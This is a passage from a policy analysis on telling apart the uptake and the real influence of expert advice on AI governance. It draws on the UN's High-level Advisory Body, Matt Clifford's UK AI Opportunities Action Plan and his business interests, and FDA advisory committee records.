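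Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone could restrain industry, but they disagreed about how much it helps. One thought that forcing officials to disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help slightly, while another considered America's lobbying disclosure law effective because the government enforces it strictly. The 2026 filings support both views. The public knows that AI companies' lobbying reached a record only because of the disclosure law, but outsiders still cannot tell what the companies asked for.

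Wei and colleagues are more hopeful about governments that employ their own technical staff. The former Office of Technology Assessment is an encouraging example, though Congress sided with the manufacturers despite the office's analysis of taggants.

Birhane and colleagues also draw some lessons from other industries. They cite research on tobacco that calls for binding rules on contact between companies and officials, and an OECD report that recommends involving a wide range of interests. They admit that campaigners in these industries have often failed to curb corporate power. Tobacco is also an imperfect model because an AI regulator needs developers' data, whereas a health ministry can do without a cigarette maker's help. The regulator could still take that data in writing and publish whatever is not a genuine trade secret.

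Few of these measures cover the choice of topic. Before appointing a panel, a ministry could publish the question it plans to ask, list the companies it has met with about that question, and allow two weeks for comments.

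## How can one tell whether advice changed a decision?

To find out which safeguards against capture work, governments must be able to tell when advice changed a decision. The usual measure, a count of adopted recommendations, is easy to produce, but a minister can raise it by appointing advisers who will probably recommend what the ministry already plans to do.

Uptake is the extent to which a recommendation appears in a later law, rule or official decision. Influence is the difference between what the government did and what it would have done without the advice. Anyone can look up uptake, but nobody can observe influence directly, because we never see what would have happened otherwise.

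Suppose an adviser in one country makes 50 recommendations and the government adopts them all, but officials had already planned 45 of them. In another country, a panel makes seven recommendations and the government adopts two, neither of which would have happened otherwise. Uptake is 100% in the first country and 29% in the second. But only 10% of the adviser's recommendations changed a decision, compared with 29% of the panel's.

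Influence also depends on what was changed. If the adviser's five changes include a website and an annual prize, while the panel's two create an inspectorate and a duty to report accidents, the panel had more influence.

### What each method can prove

The simplest method is to compare each recommendation with the law that followed, as the table for California's SB 53 does. This shows how much of the advice lawmakers adopted and where they weakened it. It can't show that the advice caused a clause, because lawmakers and advisers may both have taken the idea from someone else.

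If officials published a draft before they received the advice, a researcher can rule out the advice as the source of anything already in that draft. Comparing successive drafts helps date a change, and notes like those from the chairs of the EU's code can show who asked for it. But lobbyists and foreign governments are often trying to influence officials in the same weeks as the advisers, and many governments never publish their drafts.

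Interviews can help show whether advice changed a decision, but advisers like to believe they mattered and officials like to say they listened to experts. Researchers therefore check interviews against emails, minutes and dates. In process tracing, they reconstruct a decision step by step and ask what evidence each possible cause would have left behind. For example, a report might have caused a minister's decision if she read it before deciding, but not if it reached her afterwards.

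Some evidence is much more informative when it is found than when it isn't. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a panel persuaded a minister to require incident reports. She searches for an email in which he says he opposed the idea until he read the panel's work. Ministers seldom write such things down, so she might have a 20% chance of finding one if the panel did persuade him, and a 1% chance if it didn't. Finding the email would raise her estimate to about 90%, but finding nothing would lower it only to about 26%.

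A British case from December 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of advice from that of other events. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's own model testers, briefed him on the growing risks. But the Department for Work and Pensions had also just suffered a cyberattack. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham's attention. That could well be right, since a prime minister may read a warning more carefully after an attack. To judge the letter's influence, a researcher would need to know when it arrived and whether officials had already proposed the committee.

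Researchers can also compare a place that had a panel with similar places that didn't. If ten states with panels pass six audit laws and ten without pass five, the panels probably account for few of the six. The comparison is only fair if the states were equally interested in AI beforehand, and governments that appoint panels are probably more interested than most. Legislators also read other states' reports. Illinois legislators, for example, could read the California report even though their state did not commission it.

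A government could make it much easier to tell whether advice changed a decision by writing down its plans before its advisers report and publishing them alongside the advice. This would cost almost nothing, but ministers who want credit for listening have little reason to do it.

### Seven recommendations at the UN

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. The United Nations chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from over 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity. In September 2024 the body published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven recommendations.

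The UN Secretary-General's advisory body argued mainly that most countries had no part in governing AI. Only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all seven prominent recent initiatives on AI governance, and 118 had joined none, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | The General Assembly created one in August 2025 | Adopted |
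| A policy dialogue twice a year | A yearly dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 | Adopted, but less frequent |
| An exchange for AI standards | The UN's telecommunications agency and partners opened a database of standards in 2025 | Partly adopted |
| A network to build skills and capacity | A UN-backed network started in Geneva in July 2026 | Adopted |
| A global fund for AI | Guterres was still calling for one in September 2026 | Not adopted |
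| A global framework for AI data | A UN working group covers data governance in general | Not adopted |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The UN has an office for all digital and emerging technologies | Partly adopted |

By this count, the UN adopted three of the seven recommendations, partly adopted two and did not adopt two. A stricter scorer could mark down the dialogue for meeting half as often as the advisers wanted, and a more generous one could give credit for the working group on data.

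The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) claims that the recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which governments first committed to the panel and the dialogue. The final report is unlikely to have done so, because the advisers released it on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Compact after months of negotiation. A draft of the Compact from that April already contained both the panel and the dialogue.

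The advisers' interim report of December 2023 is more likely to have influenced the decision, because it came before that draft and argued for regular scientific assessments of AI. But Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, modeled on the climate panel. The same UN office supported both the advisers and the negotiations, so ideas could have passed in either direction before anyone published them. The advisers probably made the panel more likely and may have shaped its design, but the UN might well have created one without them.

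The capacity network may also have come from something other than the advice. China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that passed in July 2024, two months before the final report. According to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, news of the network's launch came from Fudan University in Shanghai, whose president attended the ceremony.

The fund shows the limits of the advisers' influence most clearly. In July 2026, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it (Berker, 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). In September he was still only calling for it (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*). Panels and meetings are fairly cheap, but a fund that builds computing infrastructure in developing countries needs large contributions. Guterres is also stepping down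 after a decade (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), so the fund will need his successor's support.

### Fifty recommendations in Britain

Within days of winning the 2024 election, the British government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for growing the country's AI industry. He led the review for six weeks that summer. The AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations.

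The UK government replied the same day. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), it agreed with 47 recommendations and partially agreed with two. On the remaining one, about copyright, it said only that it had launched a consultation. The law firm Wiggin also counted 47 agreements in *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, but another firm, Burges Salmon, counted 48. According to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government's publicity generally referred to all 50.

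A response of "agree" could also commit the government to little. Clifford asked for a ten-year commitment to invest in computing power, and the government agreed to write a ten-year roadmap. He wanted ministers to require all regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI innovation, but ministers agreed only that departments would "request" this from regulators with significant AI activities. The government answered each of six recommendations on data by saying that the technology department would "explore" how to take it forward.

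A year later, the UK government had met 38 of the 50 recommendations by its own assessment, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) reported slower progress on regulation, where the government had met only half of the recommendations.

The table below follows six recommendations from the plan and adds what is known about whether they changed anything.

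| Recommendation | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Expand public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030 | The government committed £2 billion | Fairly good: ministers had shelved computing projects in August 2024 |
| Create AI Growth Zones for data centres | The government designated five | Some: the zones were a new policy |
| Create a unit to back British AI companies | The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million | Some: the unit was new |
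| Continue to support and grow the AI Safety Institute | It received £240 million and a new name | Weak: it had existed since 2023 |
| Make copyright rules on AI training at least as competitive as the EU's | The government dropped its preferred reform | No lasting influence so far |
| Require all regulators to report yearly on AI innovation | Regulators are to begin yearly reports | Some, though ministers softened the wording |

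The case that Clifford's advice influenced policy is strongest for computing power. In August 2024, while he was working on his recommendations, the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced. Five months later it accepted his target of a twentyfold increase, and it has since put £750 million into the next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh. Scientists and companies had also protested against the cuts, so he may not deserve all the credit. The government's progress report also lists Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as an achievement, though the previous government had announced it in 2023.

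The copyright recommendation looks like advice that ministers were going to follow anyway. They opened their consultation on 17 December 2024, four weeks before the plan appeared, according to BTO's *UK government publishes AI Opportunities Action Plan and invites views*. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that their preferred option, letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, matched what Clifford wanted. But he had finished leading the review in September, so the published dates can't rule out that he persuaded ministers in private before the consultation opened.

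Musicians, publishers and film-makers objected to the opt-out, and in March 2026 the government abandoned its preference for it. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, welcomed the change in *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*. Anyone who assessed the plan on its first day from the government's publicity would have counted this recommendation as a success.

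The safety institute has the opposite problem, because the recommendation succeeded but a promise attached to it has not been fulfilled. In its response to Clifford, the government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body and would consult on a law for the most powerful models. The institute has grown to more than 100 researchers, and the autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). But in November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

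A recommendation can also count as met before it has much effect. The government wrote that it still had to bring the Growth Zones "from designation to delivery". Many of Clifford's proposals concerned AI in public services. *Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June by another group of MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found no clear plan for achieving the government's vision of digital services.

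### Clifford's interests

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in young technology companies. Democracy for Sale used a freedom of information request to show in *Revealed* that the firm held stakes in 449 of them. He also had dozens of personal investments. The government had not published the full list when it accepted his plan.

He also had not declared a role with an AI investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt. He told Democracy for Sale that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings of the fund's advisory board and that he had not advised on any AI company (*Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*).

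The prime minister appointed Clifford as an adviser to help carry out the plan, on the condition that he make no new AI investments, stay out of matters in which he had a financial interest, and try to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company. The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists these conditions for the adviser's job, which began the day the plan came out, but lists none for the weeks in which he led the review, when they would have mattered more.

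In *Who is Matt Clifford?*, Kobie reports the film-maker Beeban Kidron's complaint that if you listen only to people who stand to benefit from a policy, you will hear that it is a great idea. Her objection is about the quality of the advice, not whether the government would have acted differently with an adviser other than Clifford. Ministers already knew his views, since he had represented the previous prime minister at the Bletchley Park summit. They may have wanted a plan for growth and chosen someone who would write one. If so, the choice of adviser shaped the policy more than anything he wrote.

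Clifford left the adviser's job in the summer of 2025, and in September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. He reports to Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Cuéllar co-led the expert report behind California's SB 53.

At first Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The science minister explained in a letter to her that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford resigned two days after Onwurah wrote.

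Neither man's new job shows that his earlier advice was biased. But a declaration of interests can't list a job that nobody has offered yet, and an adviser who hopes to work in the industry has a reason to please it. A waiting period before advisers join companies affected by their advice would reduce this worry, but it would also deter some good candidates.

### How often does a regulator follow its advisers?

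The British government agreed with 94% of Clifford's recommendations. A comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has consulted outside experts about medicines and medical devices for decades, helps show whether that is unusual. The FDA's advisory committees vote in public on specific questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then makes its own decision.

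*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined all 376 meetings in that period where a committee voted. The FDA's decision agreed with the committee's recommendation 78% of the time and differed in the other 83 or so cases. In three quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers. It was more likely to depart from their advice when the committee was divided.

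In a later study of drugs alone, Daval and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA approved 97% of the drugs its committees favoured, but also about a third of those they opposed. The two studies covered different products and kinds of decision. A company can submit new data after a negative vote, so a later approval does not always mean the agency rejected the advice.

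The FDA's 78% agreement with its advisory committees doesn't prove that the committees influenced 78% of its decisions. FDA staff write the committee's questions and give it their own analysis of the data, so the agency and the committee may agree because they read the same evidence. The agency also chooses which products to send to a committee, and it often chooses difficult ones. If it sent only easy cases, agreement would rise even though the committees would matter less.

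The FDA's record is still a reason to be cautious about the British figure. Its advisers answer narrow questions using years of trial data, yet the agency departs from their advice about a fifth of the time. A government that accepts nearly all of a broad plan on the day it comes out has probably either discussed the contents with the author beforehand or agreed to things that commit it to very little.

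### Influence that nobody can count

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, argued in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that officials seldom apply a finding directly. More often, ideas spread slowly and change how people think about a problem. Officials may not remember where they first came across an idea, so an interviewer could miss its influence.

A shared vocabulary is one sign that advice changed a decision. The expert group the EU set up in 2018 gave officials, companies and campaigners a common list of seven requirements to argue over, including human oversight and transparency, though it did not invent those ideas. When the Commission later drafted the AI Act, nobody had to start by agreeing on what trustworthy AI meant. A researcher could trace the words from one document to the next, but it would be much harder to show that different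 words would have made the law weaker.

Advisory work also trains people. An official who spends a year organising a panel learns which experts to call and which claims to doubt, and she may use that knowledge in decisions the panel never discussed. Advisers also learn about government. Clifford and Cuéllar took what they had learned to Anthropic, so the public may have paid for training that now helps the company deal with governments.

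A panel can influence policy simply by delaying it. Weiss noted that officials sometimes answer a demand for action by pointing out that a study is under way. If a minister postpones a law for 18 months until a panel reports, the delay may matter more than anything the panel recommends, but it won't appear in a table of recommendations. Delay can be useful if officials learn something that prevents a serious mistake. A researcher can look for delay by checking whether the minister had a bill ready when he appointed the panel.

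Advice can also matter after a politician has made a decision, by giving her the political cover to carry it out. A minister who wants to require audits might not dare to propose them alone, and a panel's support could help her win over the finance ministry. Without the panel there might have been no law, even though the panel didn't give her the idea. If she had the votes anyway, the panel only made the announcement look better. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to find out how close the minister came to giving up.

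Advice that one official rejects may still affect someone else. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of an FDA committee would accept a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. The following year Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, largely restricted its coverage to patients in clinical trials because it also doubted the evidence. Medicare did its own review, so it might have reached the same decision without the committee. But if the committee's advice did influence Medicare, a count of how often the FDA follows its advisers would miss that effect.
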